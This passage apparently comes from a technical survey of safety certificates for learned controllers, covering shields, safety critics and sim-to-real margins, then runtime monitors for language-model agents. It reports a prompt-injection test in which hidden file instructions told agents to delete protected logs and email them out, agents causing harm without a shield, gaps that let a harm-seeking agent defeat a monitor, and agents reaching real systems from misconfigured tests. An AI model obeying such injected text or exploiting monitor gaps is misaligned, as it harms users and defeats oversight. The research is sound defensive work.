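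Control switch works better when the limit allows several costs per episode. Suppose the limit is 5, each unsafe step costs 1, and the guide keeps the expected future cost within 5 from any state. The student can incur a cost of 1 before the guide takes over, so the bound for the whole episode is 6, ignoring discounting. Training the guide to a limit of 4 would lower the bound to 5. This adjustment works only if the guide meets its limit from every state where it might take over from the student, including states it never visited in training.

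Yang and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must navigate to a goal while avoiding hazards and fragile vases. Each unsafe interaction incurs a penalty of 1, and episodes last up to 1,000 steps.

| Environment | Robot | Obstacles | Objects that move between episodes | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Point | 1 hazard | None | 5 |
| Semi-dynamic | Car | 4 hazards, 4 vases | The goal | 8 |
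| Dynamic | Point | 8 hazards, 1 vase | All | 25 |

Across ten runs of each method, control switch kept the average cost within the limit throughout training in all three environments. The only other method to do so relied on an expert policy already trained on the target task. When trained from scratch, CPO and a Lagrangian method broke the limit early in training, and in the dynamic environment they never became safe. Training them on the source task first did little to make them safer and sometimes made the final policy worse. Linear decay exceeded the limit in the semi-dynamic and dynamic environments.

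The students trained with control switch were also the only ones that ended up both safe and successful in all three environments when acting alone. Both parts of the method seem necessary. In the static environment, a student that learned only from the guide's actions stayed safe during training but didn't find a good safe policy, while one that always acted for itself broke the limit early on.

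These results are good evidence that a guide helps, but they are averages over ten runs. The source and target tasks also run in the same simulator, so the safety dynamics match by construction. The comparison leaves out the guide's training. Yang and colleagues justify this by noting that one guide can serve many tasks.

### Transferring an estimate of risk

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) trains a safety critic on an easier task, where failures are acceptable, and transfers it to a new one. The critic is a neural network that estimates the discounted probability of a future failure after each action. On the new task, it blocks every action with an estimated risk above a threshold ε, and the policy chooses among the rest.

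The theorem states that every policy the learner tries on the new task has a discounted failure probability of at most ε. It assumes that the critic is optimal (its estimate is exactly right for every state and action in its training data) and that these data cover everything the policy encounters later. The critic learns the risks of the first environment, so its estimates can be exact on the new task only if the safety dynamics are the same.

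Another assumption is that any action that can cause an immediate failure does so with probability greater than ε. Without discounting, an exact critic would then block every such action, and the policy would never fail as long as it always had an allowed action left. Many real risks are smaller. A walking robot might have a 2% chance of slipping on each step, well below the 10% threshold used in the experiments.

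Discounting weakens the argument further. By default, the experiments use a discount factor of 0.7, which the critic applies even to failure in the next step. If an action has a 0.12 probability of immediate failure and is otherwise safe, the critic estimates its risk as 0.084 and allows it. If the critic's estimates come from a policy that rarely takes such actions, a new policy could take ten of them in one episode and fail with probability 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%. The critic also allows an action that leads to a certain fall seven steps ahead, because it estimates the risk as 0.7⁷, or about 0.08. By the time the estimate rises above the threshold, the robot may have no way to avoid falling.

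Srinivasan and colleagues assume an optimal critic only in the analysis, not in the experiments. Their implementation also departs from the theory. During training, the critic estimates the risk of the unrestricted policy instead of the restricted one, because otherwise it was so pessimistic at first that it rejected most safe actions. If the critic rejects every action that the policy samples, the robot takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

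The critic was tested on three simulated tasks. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell into the lava in about 1% of cases while learning. In the second task, a four-legged robot that had practised running at 0.3 metres per second had to learn to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time with the critic, and about three times as often with the same learning algorithm and no critic. In the last task, a robot hand had to turn a cube further than it had in practice. With the critic, the hand dropped the cube less often than with any other method, but it turned the cube more successfully without the critic.

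One variant changed the dynamics by increasing the friction under the four-legged robot's feet by 25%, and Srinivasan and colleagues report that the method still worked. The result is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't apply to this variant, and success on a grippier floor gives little information about a slippery one. A safety critic can therefore reduce accidents on a new task, but, like ProSh, it can't certify a limit on them without a bound on its errors.

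### New obstacles

A robot in a new building faces different obstacles but moves the same way. *Safe Planning via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) describes a shield for this situation. Engineers supply a backup policy and a set of stable states from which that policy is known to keep the robot safe forever. For a car, the backup policy brakes, and the stable states are those where the car is at rest away from any obstacle.

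At each step, the shield uses the known equations of motion to simulate one step of the learned policy, followed by up to N steps of the backup policy. If the simulation reaches a stable state without passing through an unsafe one, the shield allows the learned policy's action. Otherwise the backup policy acts.

The proof shows that the backup policy can always bring the robot to a stable state. This is true at first because the robot starts in one. If the shield allows an action, it has just checked that the backup policy can recover from the next state. If the shield rejects the action, the backup policy takes the next step along a path that has already been checked. The robot therefore stays safe indefinitely, provided that the equations are exact and contain no randomness.

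The check starts from the robot's current state, so it doesn't have to cover every possible arrangement of obstacles in advance. Bastani estimates that one method of verifying a policy ahead of time would need more than 10³⁰ years for 200 steps of a pole-balancing task. The shield's check takes 26 milliseconds per action with N = 100.

In one experiment, a simulated bicycle had to travel one unit forward past two round obstacles. The obstacles had a radius of 0.05 during training, and Bastani then increased it to 0.2. Under the learned policy alone, the share of visited states that were safe fell from 0.97 to 0.42. With the shield, every visited state was safe in 100 simulated runs, before and after the change.

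The comparison depends on what information the shield and the policy had. The shield received the exact positions and sizes of the new obstacles, which it needs to determine which states are unsafe. The neural network received only the obstacles' sideways positions, so it couldn't tell that they had grown. The bicycle's dynamics didn't change. The experiment therefore shows that a shield can enforce a new description of the unsafe states without retraining the policy, but it doesn't test whether a shield can handle a change that nobody has described.

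The shield also can't make the old policy useful in its new surroundings. With the larger obstacles, the backup policy acted almost all the time, so the bicycle was safe mostly because it had stopped. Even with the original obstacles, the bicycle got stuck in about half the runs.

If the robot's own dynamics change, the shield needs new equations, unless it is a robust shield, like the ones built from data, and its set of possible transition probabilities includes the new probabilities. For example, if a shield is built for fans that stop with probability 0.01 to 0.05, its guarantee also holds for a new machine whose fan stops with probability 0.03, but not for one whose fan stops with probability 0.08.

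### Keeping the old task safe

Learning a new task can also make a policy unsafe on the old one, because training changes network weights that both tasks use. This matters for a robot that alternates between two jobs. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) presents a method of the same name that prevents this. For each state of the old task, the method needs a list of the actions that could lead to an unsafe state in the next step, but it doesn't need the transition probabilities.

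The procedure has three steps:

1. Find every critical state, meaning every state with at least one unsafe action, and list the safe actions there.
2. Calculate how far each weight of the network can move before the policy might choose an unsafe action in some critical state.
3. Train on the new task with PPO, and after every update move any weight that has left its allowed range back to the nearest end of the range.

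The second step uses the same interval calculation as the analysis of a fixed network, but the limits apply to the weights as well. Suppose that next to a hole, each action's score is a single weight, 3 for the safe action and 1 for the unsafe one. If each weight may move by up to 0.9, the safe score is at least 2.1 and the unsafe score is at most 1.9, so the safe action always has the higher score. If training on the new task pushes the unsafe action's weight to 4, the algorithm moves it back to 1.9.

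When a state has several safe actions, the calculation uses their total probability. If M actions are safe and their total probability is above M/(M + 1), at least one of them has probability above 1/(M + 1). The unsafe actions together have less than 1/(M + 1), so the most likely action must be safe. With two safe actions, for instance, a total above two thirds is enough.

The theorem guarantees that every policy within the allowed ranges chooses a safe action in every critical state of the old task. It requires a finite number of states and actions, at least one safe action in every critical state, and an original policy that already passes the test by some margin. It also requires the robot to take its most likely action every time, so it can't cover a limit like the one in the running example, where the best safe policy has to randomise.

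Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on two small grid games. In Frozen Lake, the agent walks to a goal without falling into holes, and the holes are in different places in the new task. In Poisoned Apple, the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones, and the apples are in different places in the new task. They compared SafeAdapt with unrestricted training and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task. The table shows averages over ten runs.

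| Game and method | Old task: critical states with a safe choice | Old task: safe episodes | Old task: reward | New task: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, original policy | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Frozen Lake, unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, original policy | 100% | 100% | 1.96 | −0.04 |
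| Poisoned Apple, unrestricted | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

SafeAdapt preserved safety on the old task without reducing reward on the new one. Reward on the old task sometimes fell, by about half in Poisoned Apple. On larger versions of Frozen Lake, up to 8 by 8 squares, SafeAdapt still preserved safety on the old task but did slightly worse on the new one.

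### Why the new task still needs its own certificate

SafeAdapt's guarantee doesn't extend to the new task, because the list of unsafe actions describes the old task. In Frozen Lake, if the new map has a hole where the old map had solid ice, the list still counts a step onto that square as safe. The network there also receives an input that identifies the task, and the theorem covers the network's choices only when that input indicates the old task.

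The published results for the new tasks give rewards and success rates but no safety rates. In Frozen Lake, a reward of 1.00 implies safety in the tested episodes, because a fall ends the episode with no reward. In Poisoned Apple, the agent can eat a poisoned apple and still succeed, so success does not imply safety. The original policy has a success rate of 100% on the new task but a reward of −0.04, one point below SafeAdapt's, probably because it eats one poisoned apple along the way.

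Certifying the new task in the same way would require a second list of unsafe actions and a policy that already avoids them. The engineers could train that policy in a simulator, then calculate weight ranges that keep it safe on both tasks. They can't use the original policy unless it is also safe on the new task.

Another option is to limit how far the new policy can differ from one with a known violation probability. Anisimov and colleagues describe a 2025 method, SPoRt, that does this starting from a base policy and data on its safety. The new policy may make any action at most α times as likely as the base policy does. Over T steps, any sequence of events therefore becomes at most α^T times as likely, so the violation probability grows by at most the same factor.

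Suppose the base policy has a violation probability of 0.001 over 100 steps. With α = 1.02, the new policy's violation probability is at most 1.02¹⁰⁰ × 0.001, or about 0.007. With α = 1.1, the factor is almost 14,000, so the bound is useless. The method can therefore certify small changes to a policy, or larger ones in short episodes. The base policy's violation probability must also come from the environment where the new policy will act.

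### From the simulator to the machine

None of the experiments above involved a physical robot. A guide, critic or shield developed in a simulator has the same guarantee on a real machine only if the simulator models the safety dynamics correctly, and no simulator does so exactly. Engineers can measure the difference between the simulator and the machine and add it to the safety margin.

When the braking vehicle described earlier is moving at 2 metres per second, its monitor allows coasting only if the detector reports the obstacle more than 1.5 metres away. This distance assumes that the vehicle brakes at 2 metres per second squared, as it does in the simulator, but the real brakes may be weaker.

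The engineers can take the real vehicle to an empty hall, make 299 full stops, and calculate the braking strength of each. Suppose the weakest is 1.8 metres per second squared. If more than 1% of all stops were weaker than that, the chance of seeing none of them in 299 independent stops would be less than 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%. The engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of real stops are weaker than 1.8.

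The monitor then uses 1.8 in place of 2. This raises the stopping distance from 1 metre to 1.11, so the detected distance must exceed 1.61 metres before the vehicle may coast. Getting this figure doesn't require causing a collision, which is a major advantage over estimating the accident rate directly.

A margin on braking strength adjusts automatically to the vehicle's speed, as long as the brakes are no weaker at higher speeds. Suppose the engineers had instead noted that the real vehicle needed at most 0.11 metres more to stop than the simulated one, and added that distance to the margin. The result would be the same at 2 metres per second, but at 4 metres per second the weaker brakes add 0.44 metres, so the margin would be 0.33 metres too small. A new reward for faster delivery could cause this failure even if the vehicle and the floor haven't changed.

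The 1% applies to each stop, so if a shift includes 20 emergency stops, the chance that at least one is weaker than 1.8 could be as high as 20%. Bringing this down to 1% per shift takes about 5,990 test stops. Testing 299 whole shifts and recording the weakest stop in each takes about as many stops, and also works if the stops within a shift are related, for example because the brakes get hot.

Some teams train in a simulator that randomly varies physical properties, hoping that the real machine's properties fall within the simulated range. Srinivasan and colleagues varied the friction under the four-legged robot's feet and the weight of its body and legs. This can make a policy more reliable, but a good average across simulated floors can hide a floor on which the policy is dangerous. A certificate for a particular building must cover the worst case in the range, and it needs measurements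 showing that the building falls within that range.

A walking robot may have no single quantity, like braking strength, that determines whether it falls. Engineers can then compare the simulator's transition probabilities with the robot's and add the total variation allowance, but this allowance quickly becomes too large in long episodes. Or they can test the finished policy on the robot itself, but then the certificate covers only that policy.

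A measured margin also applies only to conditions like those in the tests. A wet floor, a heavier load or worn brake pads can make real stops weaker than the test stops. The operator should therefore keep recording stops after deployment. The certificate allows for about three stops in 300 to be weaker than 1.8. If ten of the next 300 are, someone has to measure the brakes again.

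## Applying the method to language-model agents and general-purpose AI

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by calling tools, such as commands that read a file or send an email. The model receives the result of each call before it chooses the next one. The agent's state is the entire transcript up to that point, so nobody can list all the possible states or the probabilities of moving between them. Engineers can still build a safety model by reducing the transcript to a few facts relevant to harm and estimating the transition probabilities from logs.

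### From logs to a risk estimate

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, build a monitor in this way, which they first released under the name Pro2Guard. One of their examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The method has five steps:

1. Choose predicates, which are statements that are either true or false at any moment. Here they are "the stove is on", "the robot is in the kitchen" and "the robot has been away for ten minutes".
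2. Run the agent repeatedly and translate each log into a sequence of abstract states, one for each combination of true and false predicates.
3. Count how often one abstract state follows another and turn the counts into probabilities. In the example, the stove came on in 31 of the 184 steps that began with the robot in the kitchen and the stove off, which gives about 0.17.
4. For each abstract state, calculate the probability of never reaching an unsafe one.
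5. While the agent runs, look up this probability for the current state and intervene if it is below a threshold θ.

The predicates are the abstraction function. Three predicates give at most eight abstract states, and the engineers remove any combinations that can't occur. The resulting model is a Markov chain instead of an MDP. It has no actions, because its transition probabilities already include the agent's choices.

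Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, do a similar calculation with five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". The level depends on the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. At the "mild" level, the agent stays there with probability 0.74, moves to "elevated" with probability 0.13, and commits a violation with probability 0.13. At the "elevated" level, it commits a violation in the next step with probability 0.07. Starting from "mild", the probability of a violation within two steps is therefore

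0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.24.

Within five steps it is about 0.46.

Koohestani's AgentGuard (2025) also verifies an agent's behaviour while the agent runs, according to *Beyond Component Testing* (2026). *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to help choose the abstraction, whereas ProbGuard relies on an expert to choose it.

### The effect on completed tasks

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model. They estimated the Markov chain from 30 logged runs of each task. When the estimated probability of staying safe fell below the threshold θ, the monitor either stopped the run or warned the agent in its prompt and let it reconsider.

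| Intervention | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping at a threshold of 0.9 reduced unsafe runs by 38 percentage points, but it also reduced completed tasks by 49. With warnings, the agent completed about as many tasks as it did with stopping at 0.3, and had half as many unsafe runs.

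Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor in a driving simulator, where the controller isn't a language model. It warned before every violation. With θ at 0.3, it raised no false alarms in safe drives, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. The earliest warning in the study came 38.66 seconds ahead, with θ at 0.7, but that setting also raised a false alarm in every safe drive.

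If the chain were exact and stopping were always harmless, the stopping mode would certify that the probability of a violation is at most 1 − θ. A run that starts in a state with a safety probability of at least θ meets this bound even without the monitor, and stopping some runs early can only lower the probability of a violation. If the starting state's safety probability is below θ, the monitor stops the run at once. The measured violation rates are all within this bound.

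Neither condition is easy to meet. If the monitor stops the robot outside the kitchen, the stove stays on. For the chain, Wang and colleagues calculate that estimating the relevant probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 185 to 1,016 runs, depending on the task, but they used 30. They present the results as evidence that the monitor is useful, not as a certificate. Even with an exact chain, the warning mode wouldn't have this bound, because the chain describes an agent that receives no warnings, and a warning changes the agent's behaviour.

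### Whether the predicates capture enough

A chain gives the right probabilities only if the current abstract state contains everything in the transcript that matters for predicting the next state. Dhodapkar and Pishori tested this on 357 logs of a Claude Sonnet agent carrying out 40 office and programming tasks in a simulated environment. The current risk level alone predicted the next level correctly 75.3% of the time. Adding the previous level raised this to 81.6%, and adding the one before that raised it to 83.6%. A statistical test rejected the assumption that only the current level matters.

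One feature missing from the chain is the kind of task. An agent at the "mild" level commits a violation within five steps with probability 0.85 in communication tasks, but below 0.05 in system administration and debugging tasks. Omitting the kind of task, like omitting the robot arm's clogged filter, produces an average that is wrong for both groups. The chain even rates "mild" as more dangerous than "critical", because most of the "mild" states come from the risky kinds of task.

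Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore fit a separate chain for each kind of task. On 72 held-out logs, their monitor detected 94.7% of violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms in 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% of violations and raised false alarms in 38.2% of safe runs.

Most of that success may come from knowing the kind of task. In the full set of logs, all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs contain a violation, compared with 6 of the other 157. A rule that flags every communication and data-handling run, whatever the agent does, would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and raise false alarms in 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). The labels are also crude, because an email sent after the agent has accessed sensitive data counts as a leak even if the agent removed that data from the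 message.

Better prediction doesn't always make a better safety model. When Dhodapkar and Pishori removed the record of which data the agent had accessed, next-state accuracy rose from 74.0% to 80.9%, but nobody can define a data leak without that record. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of models that predict the consequences of actions, also concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety.

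*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a more systematic check. It compares a chain that uses only the current state with one that also uses the previous state, then tests whether the chosen chain predicts how long held-out runs take to succeed. The chain passed in all seven simulated agent systems. Logs from two widely used agent benchmarks remain to be tested, so the results so far are weak evidence about real agents.

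A predicate can also be wrong about the current state, because one such as "this message contains personal data" usually depends on a detector that makes mistakes. Several detectors may miss the same messages, just as the two cooling pumps can fail together in a storm. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper bound on the probability of a violation, and the bound holds however the errors are correlated.

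### When the model changes

Companies replace the language models behind their agents every few months, and a chain learned from the old model's logs includes the old model's choices. In the running example, if the logs come from a policy that always takes action *b*, a chain without actions gives s1 an expected cost of 0. If a new policy takes *a* half the time, the expected cost rises to 0.5, but the chain still gives 0. The MDP gives the right answer for both policies because it records a cost of 1 for *a* and 0 for *b*, regardless of how often a policy takes each action.

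Dhodapkar and Pishori ran 19 tasks with a second model, Claude Haiku, and found similar transition probabilities. They acknowledge that 19 tasks are too few to draw conclusions. Both models also come from the same company, and an agent that is better at finding unusual routes to its goal could behave quite differently.

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, avoid this problem by keeping the actions in the model. They estimate how the environment responds to each tool call in each abstract state, then build a shield that lists the calls an agent may make in that state. One permitted action always hands control to a human and ends the run safely. The certificate bounds the probability that any agent acting through the shield causes irreversible harm within a fixed number of calls, so it still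 holds if the agent's language model is replaced.

In ordinary logs, whether the agent tries an action again may depend on how it went last time, so the number of observations isn't independent of the outcomes. Sampling from a simulator avoids this problem. Baheri and Wei solve it for logs by choosing how many observations to use for each state and action before anyone examines the logs. They use exactly that many, starting with the earliest, and treat any action with too few as unknown.

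They first tested the certificate on a small grid where they could calculate the true risk. They built a shield from each of 100 fresh sets of logs, and the true worst-case risk was within the certified bound every time. This is a much better test of a 95% confidence level than three training runs.

Their second environment is a simulated file system in which the agent must get confirmation before changing protected files. They logged 4,000 runs of a simple scripted program, built one shield from them, and then applied it to the actions of language models. In 30% of runs on average, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the protected logs and email them to an outsider. Without the shield, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen2.5 family caused harm in 20.7% of its runs. With the shield, it caused none and completed 55.3% of its tasks, the same share as without it. A 3-billion-parameter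 model completed 38.7% of its tasks with the shield and only 3.3% without it, because it went back to get the missing confirmation after the shield blocked its first attempt.

Across seven agents and 1,050 runs, no shielded agent caused harm, so the average rate of harm is at most 0.29% at 95% confidence. The tested models are small and far less capable than the agents companies deploy in late 2026. However, the theorem holds regardless of how capable the agent is, as long as the rest of the system stays the same. If someone adds a tool, widens the agent's permissions or changes what counts as harm, the engineers need a new certificate.

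Even with fixed tools, the predicates have to capture enough of the system's state. Baheri and Wei tested whether the next abstract state still depends on the previous abstract state once the current state and action are known. In the file system, none of the 15 combinations of state and action with enough data showed such a dependence. When they deleted the confirmation predicate, four of seven did. The test can therefore expose a missing predicate, but passing it doesn't prove that the predicates are sufficient, because it covers only combinations that appear in the logs and checks for dependence only one step back.

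The logs also can't show that any remaining dependence is small enough to ignore. If the transcript can change the next-state probabilities by a total variation distance of up to η, the certificate needs an allowance of ηT over T calls. The largest difference that Baheri and Wei measured in the file system was about 0.042, which chance alone could have produced. If η were that large, the allowance over ten calls would be 0.42, far above the certificate's limit of 0.05. Keeping the allowance to 0.01 over ten calls would require an η of at most 0.001.

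### Transitions missing from the logs

A well-behaved agent's logs contain few or no harmful transitions. In the file-system experiment, the scripted program never took either of the two routes to harm, so a shield that treated the observed frequencies as exact assigned those routes zero probability and certified zero risk. An agent that sought harm then succeeded every time.

ProbGuard partly corrects for this in the household tasks by adding one imaginary observation to every transition that the engineers consider possible. If an agent has been in a state 20 times and four next states are possible, one that never occurred gets a probability of 1/24, or about 0.04. This prevents a false zero, but 0.04 isn't an upper bound on the true probability, since the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the same data extends to about 0.17. In the driving tests, Wang and colleagues used plain frequencies,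 which give unseen transitions a probability of zero. The chain also contains only the states that occurred in the logs, so it provides no estimate for an agent that reaches a new one.

Baheri and Wei assume the worst possible outcome for any action with too few observations, and their shield blocks the action if that outcome would put the risk over the limit. An untried action can stay available if none of its possible outcomes leads to harm, so the shield blocked only about four of the 96 combinations of state and action. A simpler rule that blocked every combination seen fewer than ten times was also safe, but it blocked 80% of the 96.

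This protection depends on the engineers' list of the possible outcomes of each action. If an outcome is missing, the guarantee is invalid, and more logs of normal operation may never reveal the omission. In 2026, AI laboratories reported that agents had reached real systems from misconfigured tests, so a boundary that had been assumed in the environment did not exist.

### A safety model of the world

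*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes certifying general-purpose AI systems with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

The world model has the same role as the robot arm's safety model, and it doesn't have to be complete either. Dalrymple and colleagues say it must cover every future effect relevant to the specification, in as much detail as the specification and setting require. Where feasible, it should over-approximate, meaning it includes everything that can happen and possibly some things that can't. As with the classical shield, the extra outcomes make the guarantee stricter but don't invalidate it.

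Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that nobody will obtain strong guarantees of this kind against the most serious AI threats in the near term. His central objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and the physical world isn't one. For example, engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but only to prove that it was free of certain internal faults. According to an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

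He also argues that the worst threats are too complex to model. Proving that a new virus is harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, while a body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect simulator, researchers would lack the measurements to start it. Scientists at Google needed years to map about a millionth of a human brain. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, where he likens the biology needed for such proofs to a thousand years of progress.

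A reader's comment on Dickson's post argues that he attacks a much broader proposal than the one its supporters make. They suggest, for instance, a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. Verifying this requires a model of the machine and of the ways someone might tamper with it, but no model of the human body. The guarantee doesn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

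This reply works when engineers can state the safety requirement at a point they control, such as the output of a machine. It is much weaker when the harm depends on people's decisions. Dickson's example is a chatbot whose answers might spread misinformation. A cautious world model could include every possible reaction to a message, but then almost any message might lead to harm in the model, and the verifier would approve hardly anything. A less cautious model would have to assume limits on how people react, and if those assumptions are wrong, the certificate is wrong too.

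Nora Ammann answers Dickson, Hatfield-Dodds and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She lists the objection that nobody can build a good enough world model, along with similar doubts about specifications and guarantees. She mainly argues that Guaranteed Safe AI deserves serious investment and that none of the critiques so far undermines this. She doesn't claim it would solve every risk from AI. Her position is easier to defend than that of Dalrymple and colleagues, who argue that the approach is necessary and the main alternatives are inadequate. A commenter on Ammann's post asks how anyone would build a sound over-approximation of human psychology, which is the hardest case for the proposal.

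Ammann now directs the largest practical test of these ideas, a programme at ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research. Dalrymple launched the programme and has since become its technical adviser. In the updated thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann recalls that the programme's aim in its original thesis, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could deliver economic benefits in business-critical and safety-critical fields.

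The programme changed direction in late 2025, when ARIA moved effort from Technical Area 2, its planned machine-learning work, to a larger set of mathematical tools for checking AI systems. ARIA now says on its *Safeguarded AI* page that it will apply those tools to cybersecurity, and that it made the change because advanced AI is progressing rapidly. It is accepting proposals for the current funding cycle until 31 October 2026 and will consider later ones in the next quarterly cycle. It expects to fund only a small number of projects through this call.

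Dickson's objections are weaker in cybersecurity than in biology, because software is a system of symbols and its code can be part of the model. Hatfield-Dodds also supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself. The proofs still depend on the model's assumptions about what an attacker can do. For example, a proof that a login program accepts only the correct password doesn't cover an attacker who has stolen it.
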